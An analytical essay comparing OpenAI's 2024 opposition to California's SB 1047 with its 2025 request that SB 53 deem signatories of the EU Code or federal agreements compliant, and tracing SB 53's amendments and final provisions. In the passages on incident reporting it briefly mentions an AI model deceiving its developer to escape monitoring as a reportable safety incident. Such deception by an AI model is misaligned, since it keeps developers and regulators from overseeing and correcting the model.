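# OpenAI's position on California's SB 53 compared with its opposition to SB 1047

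## SB 1047 and OpenAI's opposition in 2024

In August 2024 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, opposed SB 1047, a California bill to regulate the most capable AI models. A year later the legislature was considering a narrower bill, SB 53, and this time the company did not ask for a veto. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (2025), its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, instead asked the governor to treat a company as compliant with state rules once it had signed a European code of practice or a safety agreement with a US federal agency.

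Both bills deal with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Nobody can measure a model's capabilities before it exists, so lawmakers have gone by how much computation its training takes. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the later bill, defines a frontier model as a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). Developers train a foundation model on a broad set of data and design it for general use, so that people can adapt it to many tasks.

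Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53. A California bill must pass the Senate and the Assembly in the same form, so the first house votes again if the second amends it. The governor can then sign the bill, veto it or let it become law without a signature. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. SB 1047 was introduced on 7 February 2024, first passed the Senate on 21 May and passed the Assembly on 28 August, according to FastDemocracy's bill tracker, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). The Senate agreed to the amended version the next day by 29 votes to 9, as the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor* reported. OpenAI's letter arrived a week before the Assembly vote, while legislators were still amending the bill. LegiScan's *Bill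 Texts* (2024) lists one set of amendments two days before the letter and another the day after it.

### What SB 1047 required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to "covered models," defined as models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million worth of computing power to train. The term also included models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on additional data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million.

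SB 1047 aimed to prevent "critical harm," which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also included harm on that scale from a model acting with little human oversight, if the same conduct by a person would be a serious crime. The definition covered other harms of comparable gravity but excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

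Some duties began before training. The developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse and be able to promptly shut down the training and every copy of the model it controlled, though not copies that other people had downloaded and were running themselves. The developer also had to write a safety and security protocol, publish it with redactions, and follow it. The protocol had to describe how the developer would test for critical harm and when it would order a shutdown, in enough detail for an outsider to check compliance.

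Before releasing a model, the developer also had to assess whether it could cause critical harm, keep records that would let others repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. The bill's strongest provision barred the developer from releasing the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. The developer made that judgment itself, without advance approval from a state official, but could have to defend it later in court.

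The bill would also have required each developer, from January 2026, to hire an outside auditor every year and publish a redacted audit report. A senior executive would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance, and the company would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state attorney general. The bill would have protected employees who told state officials about concerns over critical harm. It would also have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, with seats for experts in weapons, AI safety and cybersecurity and for people from industry and the open-source community. The board would have had to approve a state agency's rules on audits and its updates to the computing thresholds.

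The attorney general could seek a civil penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for any later violation. The penalties applied only if a violation caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. That limit came partly from Anthropic, a rival AI developer. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported that in August legislators followed Anthropic's suggestion and removed the attorney general's power to sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe. The final text still let the attorney general ask a court to halt a violation that had not yet hurt anyone.

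Two other provisions of SB 1047 bear on OpenAI's objections. The bill did not apply where federal law preempted it, and it required the state's audit rules and safety guidance to be consistent with guidance from two federal bodies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

### The letter of 21 August

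OpenAI (2024) set out its opposition in a letter to Wiener, copied to Governor Gavin Newsom and signed by Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer. Kwon wrote that OpenAI supported the intent behind some of the bill's provisions, especially the aim that companies should develop and deploy frontier systems safely, but he objected to California doing the regulating.

Kwon argued first that national security belongs to the federal government. SB 1047 dealt with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and it assigned enforcement to the state attorney general and a new state board. Kwon thought the White House, the Department of Commerce, the National Security Council and the defense and intelligence agencies had the expertise for this and California did not. He wrote that policy would become less effective everywhere if states competed with them for the few people who understand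 the subject. He added that decisions about how openly to release models are linked to export controls and investment rules, which are federal matters.

Kwon's argument has some merit. A state agency would struggle to judge how much a model would help someone trying to build a biological weapon, and some of the relevant knowledge is classified. But SB 1047 required less of state officials than Kwon's account implies. Developers would have run the tests, and the state's guidance would have had to be consistent with guidance from the federal institutes he wanted in charge.

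Kwon also argued that a "patchwork of state laws" would slow innovation, while a single federal framework would help the United States stay ahead of China and lead on global standards. He gave no example of two state laws that a developer could not obey at the same time. He was worried about what other states might do next. That is reasonable for a company that sells one product nationwide, but it is an argument against any state law on frontier models, however well drafted.

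Kwon also warned that developers would leave California. He cited Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from the state, who saw a real risk that companies would incorporate elsewhere or decline to release models there. Kwon went further, writing that SB 1047 would lead "world-class engineers and entrepreneurs" to move away. Fortune (2024) reported that Wiener called this a "tired argument," because the bill would apply to any company offering its services to Californians, wherever it had its headquarters. Wiener's answer seems right about relocation. A company could still keep a model out of California, as Lofgren suggested, but it would give up customers in the country's most populous state.

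Last, Kwon pointed to federal efforts already under way. President Biden had issued an executive order on AI, and OpenAI and other developers had made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in July 2023. OpenAI had also endorsed three bills in Congress, which McKay describes in *OpenAI Backs Three Key Senate AI Bills*. The CREATE AI Act would give researchers access to computing power and data, and the NSF AI Education Act would pay for scholarships and training. Only the Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 4178) dealt with the safety of advanced models, by giving the US AI Safety Institute a basis in law.

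Kwon suggested that states could write targeted rules on bias in hiring and on deepfakes, and could help build data centers and power plants. He did not include regulating frontier models among the states' tasks. He compared AI with the telephone and the internet, which are regulated mainly by the federal government.

Like OpenAI, Google, Meta and a range of industry associations opposed the bill, arguing that it should regulate harmful uses of models rather than how companies develop them (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). Fortune reported that eight members of Congress urged Newsom to veto it. Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the House, also opposed it.

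### OpenAI's earlier support for regulation

The letter drew attention because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked for regulation the year before. In May 2023 he told a Senate subcommittee that his first step would be to set up a new federal agency. Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence* quotes him as wanting an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and can take the license away. Quartz's *The executive behind ChatGPT called for Congress to regulate AI* reported that he also proposed independent audits and testing requirements.

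Altman's proposed licensing system was stricter than SB 1047 in one way. It would have required developers to get the government's permission to go ahead, whereas Wiener's bill let them decide for themselves and held them responsible for the consequences. The two plans had much in common on audits and testing.

Favoring federal rules while opposing a state bill is not inconsistent on its face. Altman was speaking to Congress about a federal agency, and he was not asking California to act in its place. People who want strict rules can sensibly disagree about which government should write them. SB 1047 also drew objections from people who do not run AI companies, including Lofgren and Pelosi. A national law would have practical advantages too, since developers would not have to satisfy several states at once and the federal government could consult its own intelligence agencies.

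The opposing case rests on what the federal alternative contained in August 2024. The Senate Commerce Committee's *The Future of AI Innovation Act of 2024 Section-by-Section Summary* describes S. 4178 as a bill to support voluntary standards. The bill gave NIST's director no new enforcement authority, and its testing program did not require anyone to disclose anything. Tsalidis and Klein (2024), in *How Does FAIIA Compare to AIARA?*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, expected this reliance on voluntary cooperation to limit what the AI Safety Institute could achieve. The bill also did not become law. GovInfo's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024) lists its last action as a committee report on 18 December 2024, about two weeks before that Congress ended.

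None of the three bills that OpenAI endorsed would have required it to test a model, hire an auditor or hold back a dangerous release, although Altman had asked for a regulator that could impose such requirements. In 2024 OpenAI was consistent about which level of government should regulate frontier models, but much less consistent about how strict the rules should be. Kwon's argument would have been much stronger if Congress had been close to passing a licensing law. Because it wasn't, blocking SB 1047 meant that the United States would have no binding safety rules of this kind for the time being.

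Altman's emphasis was also shifting. According to Fortune (2025), when he returned to the Senate in May 2025 he asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down."

### Wiener and two former researchers reply

Wiener responded on the day of the letter with a press release, which PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill* quotes. He said OpenAI had not criticized "a single provision of the bill." He agreed that Congress would ideally handle the matter, but it had not done so and he doubted it would. By OpenAI's reasoning, he added, California would never have passed its data privacy law, and its residents would have no such protection. He argued that the bill would help national security by making companies test their products thoroughly, and that it required large developers only to do what they had already promised.

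Wiener's claim about the provisions is nearly right. Kwon objected to the bill giving enforcement to the attorney general and a state board, but he did not call any of the safety duties unworkable or propose an amendment. Wiener also overstated OpenAI's support for the bill. Silicon Republic quotes him as saying that OpenAI had acknowledged the core provisions as "reasonable and implementable," but Kwon had endorsed only the intent behind some of them.

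Two researchers who had resigned from OpenAI replied more harshly the next day. In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024) told Newsom and the legislature's leaders that they had joined the company to make its systems safe and had left because they no longer trusted it to develop them responsibly. They were "disappointed but not surprised" by its opposition to the bill. They wrote that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but opposed actual regulation when it was proposed.

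They also argued that the federal efforts Kwon cited were no substitute for SB 1047, because those efforts neither protected whistleblowers nor stopped a company from releasing a product that would foreseeably cause a catastrophe. If Congress passed a serious law, they said, it could override California's. They called his warning of an exodus contrived, and said that OpenAI had also threatened to leave the EU over its AI Act and then stayed. They contrasted OpenAI with Anthropic, which had asked for specific changes, got some of them, and concluded that the bill was probably beneficial on balance.

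Saunders and Kokotajlo had fallen out with OpenAI, their former employer, so their account of its motives deserves some caution. They alleged, for instance, that it had released GPT-4 early in India in breach of its own safety procedures, and that it had made departing staff choose between their equity and their right to criticize the company. Their points about the law don't depend on their credibility, though. The committee's summary of S. 4178 confirms what they said about that bill, and SB 1047 did defer to federal preemption. The comparison with Anthropic also shows that a developer with doubts could negotiate over the text.

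OpenAI replied through a spokesperson that it strongly disagreed with the way the two men had characterized its position on SB 1047.

### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His main objection in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), which Kwon had not raised, was that the bill picked out models by their size and cost. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, so the law "could give the public a false sense of security." He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and that it applied strict standards even to basic functions if a large model performed them. He wanted rules based more firmly on evidence of what AI systems can do.

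Wiener rejected these criticisms. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, published by his office, he called the suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd" and pointed out that companies building an extremely powerful technology now faced no binding restrictions from US policymakers. But he welcomed one part of Newsom's veto message.

In that part, Newsom disagreed with people who held "that California does not have a role in regulating potential national security implications" of AI. He named no company, but the view he rejected was very close to the opening argument of Kwon's letter. "A California-only approach may well be warranted," Newsom wrote, especially if Congress did not act. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before protecting the public, and he committed to working with the legislature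 on another attempt.

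## What OpenAI asked of California in August 2025

Newsom acted on his promise straight after the veto by convening the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models in September 2024. It was led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In its final report, published in June 2025, the group recommended that developers disclose how they assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and allow outside evaluation. It also recommended stronger protection for whistleblowers. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes SB 53 as an attempt to carry out these recommendations. In a press release on the California State Senate website, Wiener also presented the bill as writing into law the safety commitments that Meta, Google, OpenAI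 and Anthropic had made voluntarily.

### SB 53 as it stood in August

LegiScan's *CA SB53* lists amendments on 17 July and 2 September 2025 and none in between, so the July text was current when Lehane wrote to Newsom on 11 August. That text applied to companies that had trained or started to train a frontier model and had annual revenue above $100 million. The committee had added the revenue threshold to spare startups.

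The bill mainly required a company to write, publish and follow a safety and security protocol, which the final law calls a frontier AI framework. In the protocol, the company had to explain how it tested for catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model would contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It also had to specify which test results would count as a warning and how it would respond to them. With each new model, the company had to publish a report on its test results and its reasons for releasing it. It could redact trade secrets and anything whose disclosure would endanger security.

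The bill set no standard for how safe a model had to be. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee, told Bloomberg Law (*California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition*, 2025) that companies would be "defining their own safety protocols" and would then have to follow them. Unlike SB 1047, the bill did not prohibit any release, and a company only had to disclose whether it could shut a model down.

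The bill gave companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the attorney general, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if someone was in imminent danger. In the July text, critical safety incidents included some events that had not yet hurt anyone, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) or a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring. The bill protected employees who reported catastrophic risks or violations, and required large companies to give them an anonymous internal channel. From 2030, an independent auditor would check each year whether each company had followed its protocol. Fines could reach $10 million, but only for a repeated, knowing violation that created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe.

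### The letter, step by step

Lehane never named SB 53. He referred only to requirements "being contemplated in California," and he proposed no change to a particular clause.

He began with the AI industry's contribution to California's economy and budget, then urged the state to take the lead in aligning state rules with emerging global standards. He cited OpenAI as a company that had already accepted such standards. A week earlier it had announced it would sign the EU's Code of Practice, and it had committed to working with CAISI to test its models for capabilities that affect national security.

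OpenAI asked California to consider developers compliant with its requirements "when they sign onto a parallel regulatory framework like the CoP," or when they enter into a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. This is a form of deemed compliance, in which meeting or signing up to one set of requirements counts as meeting another.

In Lehane's version, a company would count as compliant once it signed. He did not say that it must also keep its commitments, or that it would lose its protection if it didn't. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants California to Take the Lead in Setting a National Standard* (2025) described the proposal as making signatories "presumptively compliant," which is milder than what he wrote, because a regulator can rebut a presumption with evidence and Lehane mentioned no way of doing that. He also joined the two routes with "or," so a company with a CAISI agreement could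 ignore the European code. He did not list the state requirements that would be covered. The context suggests rules on frontier safety, which in SB 53 would have included incident reports and whistleblower protection as well as published documents.

In the rest of the letter, Lehane asked the state to exempt smaller developers from rules that larger companies could bear more easily, and warned against creating a California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) for AI. OpenAI blames CEQA, a 1970 state law, for making housing much harder to build. Lehane argued that national frameworks could support tests "that a state simply cannot do," because some tests require sensitive information and expertise in national security. He added that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey state laws and would benefit if inconsistent standards burdened their American competitors. He ended by offering to make OpenAI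 the first company to sign a "California Approach" built on the existing frameworks.

OpenAI (2025) made the same request in a web post the next day. Lehane had emphasized global standards to Newsom and put the EU's code before the federal agreements, whereas the post began with the need for national standards and the danger of a "patchwork of state rules," and put the federal agreements first. It also said more directly that large firms could absorb the cost of compliance while early-stage teams often could not.

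### What the two agreements require

The EU's AI Act puts binding duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe. The Code of Practice is a voluntary way for companies to show that they meet these duties, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Companies that do not sign must still obey the Act and show their compliance by other means. The Code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter covers the most advanced models and most resembles SB 53.

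Companies that follow that chapter must always assess four risks, which CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, lists as loss of control, offensive hacking, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Before releasing a model, they must decide whether its risks are acceptable and, if not, add safeguards and assess it again. The chapter itself, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), also requires them to give the European Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy of their safety framework and a report on each model. They must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and a death within ten.

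A company that followed the Code would in several respects do more than SB 53 required. The bill did not make a company show that a risk was acceptable before releasing a model, and its reporting deadlines were mostly longer than the Code's.

The AI Office is responsible for enforcing the relevant parts of the AI Act. These took effect on 2 August 2025, nine days before Lehane's letter, but the Commission would not be able to demand information, get access to models or order recalls until 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). For models already on the market, enforcement would start in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*.

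The federal route required much less of OpenAI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced CAISI's agreement with OpenAI on 29 August 2024, eight days after Kwon's letter, along with a similar one with Anthropic. CAISI was then called the US AI Safety Institute. Under the agreements, the institute would get access to major new models before and after their release, do joint research with the companies and suggest safety improvements. NIST mentioned no penalties, no duty to act on the suggestions and no power to delay a release.

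The terms can also change without California having any say. MeriTalk reported in 2026 that CAISI had renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. By November 2026 the center had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its staff were reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Under Lehane's proposal, an agreement with the center would have satisfied California's requirements throughout these changes.

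### An example

Suppose a company with $2 billion in annual revenue trains a frontier model. It signs the Code of Practice and releases the model in California but never publishes a safety protocol there.

Under the July text of SB 53, the company has broken the law, even though it signed the Code. If this is a first, unknowing violation that put nobody at serious risk, the attorney general must notify the company and give it 30 days to fix the violation. If it publishes the protocol in that time, it pays nothing. If it doesn't, it faces a fine of up to $10,000. But a company that keeps refusing after an official notice could hardly claim ignorance, and a knowing violation carries a fine of up to $100,000 even if it creates no serious danger. That is a trivial sum for a company of this size, and the legal finding and publicity would probably matter more. In a serious case, the fines could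 rise to $1 million and then $10 million.

Under Lehane's proposal, the company has complied with California's requirements from the day it signed, so the attorney general has no violation to notify it of and cannot make it publish the protocol. This would be true even if the company also ignored the Code, because the proposal does not require it to follow the Code. Only the AI Office could respond, and in August 2025 its enforcement powers were almost a year away.

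The result is much the same if the company follows the Code faithfully. European officials then see its full safety framework, but Californians may see only a summary, or nothing.

### How the request had changed since 2024

The table sets Lehane's letter beside OpenAI's *Senate Bill 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the letter that Kwon had signed a year earlier.

| | Kwon, August 2024 | Lehane, August 2025 |
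|---|---|---|
| Addressee | Senator Wiener, with a copy to Governor Newsom | Governor Newsom |
| Request | Opposes SB 1047 outright | Names no bill; asks the state to treat companies that sign the Code or a federal agreement as compliant |
| Role for states | Hiring bias, deepfakes and infrastructure, but not frontier models | May regulate frontier models, but should accept outside frameworks in place of its own requirements |
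| Foreign rules | Cites international declarations on AI; does not mention the EU's AI Act | Treats signing the EU's Code as sufficient for California |
| Federal expertise | Federal agencies should handle weapons risks, and states would compete with them for scarce specialists | CAISI and the EU's Code can support tests that states cannot run |
| China | A federal framework would help the US keep its lead | Inconsistent rules would help Chinese companies, which would ignore state law |
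| Companies leaving | Engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California | A liability regime could push smaller developers out |

The biggest change is that Lehane, unlike Kwon, accepted that California could have requirements for frontier models. He also endorsed a European code with detailed duties on testing and reporting. PYMNTS saw this as a reversal of strategy and linked it to the failure of Republicans in Congress to impose a moratorium on state AI laws, after which the states may have looked like a quicker way to get uniform rules. It also pointed out that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the European code before committing to it, and now had a reason to want other governments to adopt the same standard.

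But the two requests would have had a similar practical effect on OpenAI. If Newsom had agreed to Lehane's proposal, the company would have had no frontier safety duties that California could enforce against it, which is also what Kwon had wanted. Many of its competitors would have qualified too. The European Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft among the Code's signatories, and xAI has signed the safety chapter. Meta is not on the list, but it could have qualified through a federal agreement.

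### Objections to the letter, and the case for it

Critics of the letter pointed out that signing an agreement is different from complying with it. In *The Safe Harbor Trap*, the blogger nomadsvagabonds distinguishes harmonization, in which governments align definitions and cut duplicate paperwork but keep their own enforcement powers, from substitution, in which one government's rules replace another's. Lehane framed his request as harmonization, but he was asking for substitution.

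The Code's text supports this objection. Samwald and colleagues write in it that even adherence to the Code "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the AI Act. Lehane was therefore asking California to give more weight to signing the Code than the EU gives to following it. The signature would also have covered models that a company sold in California but never released in Europe, to which the AI Act would not apply.

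OpenAI's best reply is that the duties overlap. If someone stole a model's weights, the company would have to tell the AI Office within five days and California's attorney general within 15, perhaps on different forms and with different definitions. Writing two sets of documents about the same risks takes time from people who could be working on those risks. This is a good argument for letting a company send California the documents it has already written for Europe, but a weak one for excusing it from sending anything. These duties also do not conflict, since a report finished in five days will meet a 15-day deadline. Lehane could have answered most of the objection by adding that companies must keep following the framework they had signed and that the attorney general could act if they stopped.

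The critics also objected that the Code requires less publication than SB 53. It asks companies to publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, while the bill required every large developer to publish its protocol. The strongest defense of the Code is that expert officials can learn more from a complete document than the public can from a redacted one. But the working group compared AI developers with tobacco companies, which had known about the dangers of smoking and concealed them. It wanted outside experts and policymakers to see what AI companies knew, and a confidential file in Brussels would not let Californians see it.

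Publishing would not have been a new burden for OpenAI either, since it had already published a safety warning voluntarily. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes the company's April 2025 report on o3 and o4-mini, which warned that the models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. SB 53 would have stopped OpenAI or a competitor from quietly ceasing to publish such warnings.

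The objection to the federal route is that CAISI is not a regulator and its agreements with companies are voluntary. Federal testing was still voluntary in August 2026, when the White House completed a framework for testing models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*).

Lehane's argument about expertise, like Kwon's before it, is stronger than this objection suggests. Even nomadsvagabonds agrees that California should not itself run tests involving classified biological threats. The governor's working group had suggested that states could draw on the expertise of federal AI institutions. California cannot order a company to work with CAISI, so it might sensibly reward companies that do.

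But SB 53, like SB 1047, left the testing to companies. The state would only receive their incident reports and check that they had published and followed their protocols. The bill also let companies redact information to protect national security, and it did not apply where it strictly conflicted with a contract between a developer and the federal government. A company could have both worked with CAISI and obeyed SB 53. The reward also seems to have been unnecessary, since OpenAI and Anthropic had signed agreements without one. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, although California had never adopted Lehane's proposal.

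Safety rules have fixed costs, which weigh more heavily on a company with 50 employees than on one with thousands. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) argued that the expense of specialist staff, monitoring technology and review committees could become a "moat" protecting established companies such as OpenAI from new competitors. A revenue threshold doesn't fully solve this problem, because a fast-growing company can cross it while still losing money.

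SB 53 already contained most of the exemption Lehane requested. The bill did not cover startups with less than $100 million in revenue, however large their models, and in September the legislature raised the threshold for the strictest duties to $500 million. The bill also created no liability for harm caused by a model, the kind of rule he said might drive small developers away. His comparison with CEQA does not fit well either, since a company could publish its documents and release its model without waiting for approval. Deemed compliance would have helped only the large developers that the bill covered, which by OpenAI's own account could absorb the cost.

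## What SB 53 became, and whether OpenAI had opposed it

The legislature narrowed SB 53 considerably in early September 2025, about three weeks after Lehane's letter. An 11 September analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53* (2025), lists thirteen changes intended "to address opposition concerns." Newsom signed the amended bill on 29 September.

### The September amendments

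The table shows four of the most important changes and whether Lehane had asked for them.

| | July text | Law as signed | Lehane's letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None | Does not mention audits |
| Revenue threshold for the strictest duties | $100 million | $500 million | Asks for exemptions for smaller developers, without a figure |
| Maximum fine | $10 million | $1 million | Does not mention fines |
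| Theft of a model's weights | Reportable even if nobody is hurt | Reportable only if it leads to death or injury | Does not mention incident reports |

The committee did not say who had asked for each change. Its register of opponents includes the Chamber of Progress, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, the Consumer Technology Association and the Business Software Association. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) opposed the bill unless the legislature amended it further. OpenAI is not on either list or among the bill's registered supporters.

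The higher revenue threshold is the change closest to what Lehane requested in his letter. Many startups and their investors also wanted relief for smaller companies, so the resemblance is weak evidence that he caused the change. Some trade groups opposed it. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and CCIA argued that the law should depend on a model's risk rather than its developer's size, citing China's DeepSeek as a small developer with an influential model. OpenAI did not benefit directly, since it was still a large developer under the new threshold.

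No public evidence connects OpenAI to the removal of SB 53's audit requirement, and the company later supported requiring audits. The governor's working group had favored independent evaluation, so removing the requirement took the bill further from the advice it was based on. Instead of undergoing audits, large developers now only have to describe how they use outside evaluators.

The final law's fines are stricter in some ways than those in the July text, which reserved its top fine for the worst repeat violations. The final law drops the grace period for minor first violations and sets a single limit of $1 million per violation, with the amount depending on severity. A company that refused to publish its safety protocol, without endangering anyone, would have risked at most $100,000 under the July text but could now be fined up to $1 million. The three trade groups complained that a company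 could owe $1 million for "a possible paperwork error" and asked for at least 60 days to correct mistakes.

The new definition of a critical safety incident is probably the most damaging change. If a foreign government stole a model's weights but had not yet used them, the developer would no longer have to tell California. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can still count as an incident before anyone is hurt, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

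Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributed the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the tech industry. The details are hard to establish. The San Francisco Public Press' *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections* reported that a legislative committee withheld any direct communications with Wiener's office about the changes, under an exemption that permitted but did not require this. In November, Wiener could not recall key details of the changes. *SB 53, the landmark AI transparency bill, is now law in California* reported that Anthropic, the company best known to have negotiated over the text, did so for weeks before endorsing it.

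### What the law requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets some duties for everyone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. With each new model, a developer must publish a short report giving the model's release date, intended uses and any general restrictions. As in the July text, developers normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but they now report it to the Office of Emergency Services, a state agency. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

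Large developers must also publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which replaces the July text's protocol. The framework covers tests and safeguards, as well as how they protect unreleased weights from theft and manage the risks of using their models internally. They must review it every year and, if they change it materially, publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. They must also include summaries of their risk assessments in the report on each model.

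Models can be dangerous before their release, so large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. The public cannot see these summaries or individual incident reports. Starting in 2027, the office will publish combined, anonymous information about incidents each year.

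SB 53 protects whistleblowers only if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The September amendments removed contractors, so the law does not protect outside testers. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

OpenAI was already doing much of this. Developers can meet the duty to report on each model with a system card, which the leading companies already publish when they release a model. The committee quotes a letter in which Anthropic wrote that the bill would formalize practices that it and many of its competitors, including OpenAI, already followed. But the attorney general can now sue a large developer that stops following them.

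According to *California governor signs landmark AI safety law* (Nolan, 2025), Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, considered SB 53's penalties relatively weak even compared with those in the EU's AI Act. He called the law "a step forward" but wanted stronger minimum standards on risk and technically rigorous outside evaluations.

### The federal route for incident reports

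One part of the law resembles what Lehane had asked for. Section 22757.13 contains the rules on incident reports, and its subsections (h) to (j) let a developer follow a federal rule instead:

1. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document. Its standards for reporting incidents must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. It does not have to require reports to California.
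2. A developer that wants to follow the federal document declares this to the office.
3. California then deems the developer to comply with section 22757.13, to the extent that it meets the federal standards.
4. If the developer fails to meet those standards, it breaks California law.
5. The arrangement ends when the developer withdraws its declaration or the office revokes the designation. The office must revoke it if the federal document no longer meets the conditions.

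Suppose a federal agency publishes guidance in which it asks developers to report incidents within ten days, and the office designates that guidance. A large developer declares that it will follow the guidance. On 1 March it discovers that thieves have stolen a model's weights and used the model to disable a hospital's computers, killing a patient.

With the declaration, the developer must report to the federal agency by 11 March instead of to the Office of Emergency Services by 16 March. If it waits until 20 March, it violates California law, and the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million, even if the federal guidance is voluntary and carries no penalty of its own. However it handles the report, the developer must still publish its framework and protect its whistleblowers.

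This arrangement could help by making weak federal guidance enforceable. But California might not hear about the hospital unless the federal agency passed the report on, and the state's annual summary of incidents would then be incomplete.

Lehane had asked for much more, because he wanted signing the EU's Code or a federal agreement to be enough. The law offers no way to comply through European rules, although large developers must explain how they take international standards into account and could cite the Code there. An agreement with CAISI would not qualify either, because it is not a law, regulation or guidance document. The federal route does not excuse any company from the law's publication requirements, and it depends on what the company does after making its declaration. California accepted that following someone else's rules can sometimes replace following its own, but only for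 one duty and with conditions that Lehane had left out.

Lehane's letter may have influenced the provision. The July text sent incident reports to the attorney general, so a route run by the Office of Emergency Services must have entered the bill after he wrote the letter. He had addressed it to Newsom, and in KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* Wiener thanks the governor for "working with us to refine the legislation." Newsom also shared Lehane's concern about duplication. Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025) quotes him as wanting to spare businesses "duplicative or conflicting requirements" if the federal government adopted standards at least as protective as California's.

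But Newsom could have gotten the idea of aligning with federal standards without OpenAI. Anthropic also preferred federal standards, and SB 1047 had already tied the state's guidance to that of federal institutes. In *SB 53 Signing Message*, Newsom asked the legislature to align the law with federal standards "if and when" they arrived, while keeping SB 53's "high bar," a condition that Lehane's proposal did not include.

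On the day SB 53 was signed, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a federal bill that would have companies evaluate advanced AI systems and collect data on the likelihood of incidents, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. California could designate such a law only if it also set incident-reporting standards that matched the state's own.

### How the companies responded

OpenAI welcomed the law about a day after the signing, in language similar to Lehane's letter. Nolan quotes the company saying it was pleased that California had created "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government," which it called the most effective approach to AI safety. It added that the law would let the state and federal governments cooperate if California implemented it correctly. OpenAI was praising the law mainly for the possibility that federal rules might one day replace part of it.

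Meta's spokesperson called SB 53 "a positive step" toward balanced regulation, but the company had been preparing to fight other state rules. The New York Times' *California governor signs sweeping AI law* (2025) reported that in August Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had pledged $200 million to two political funds that aim to elect politicians friendly to AI.

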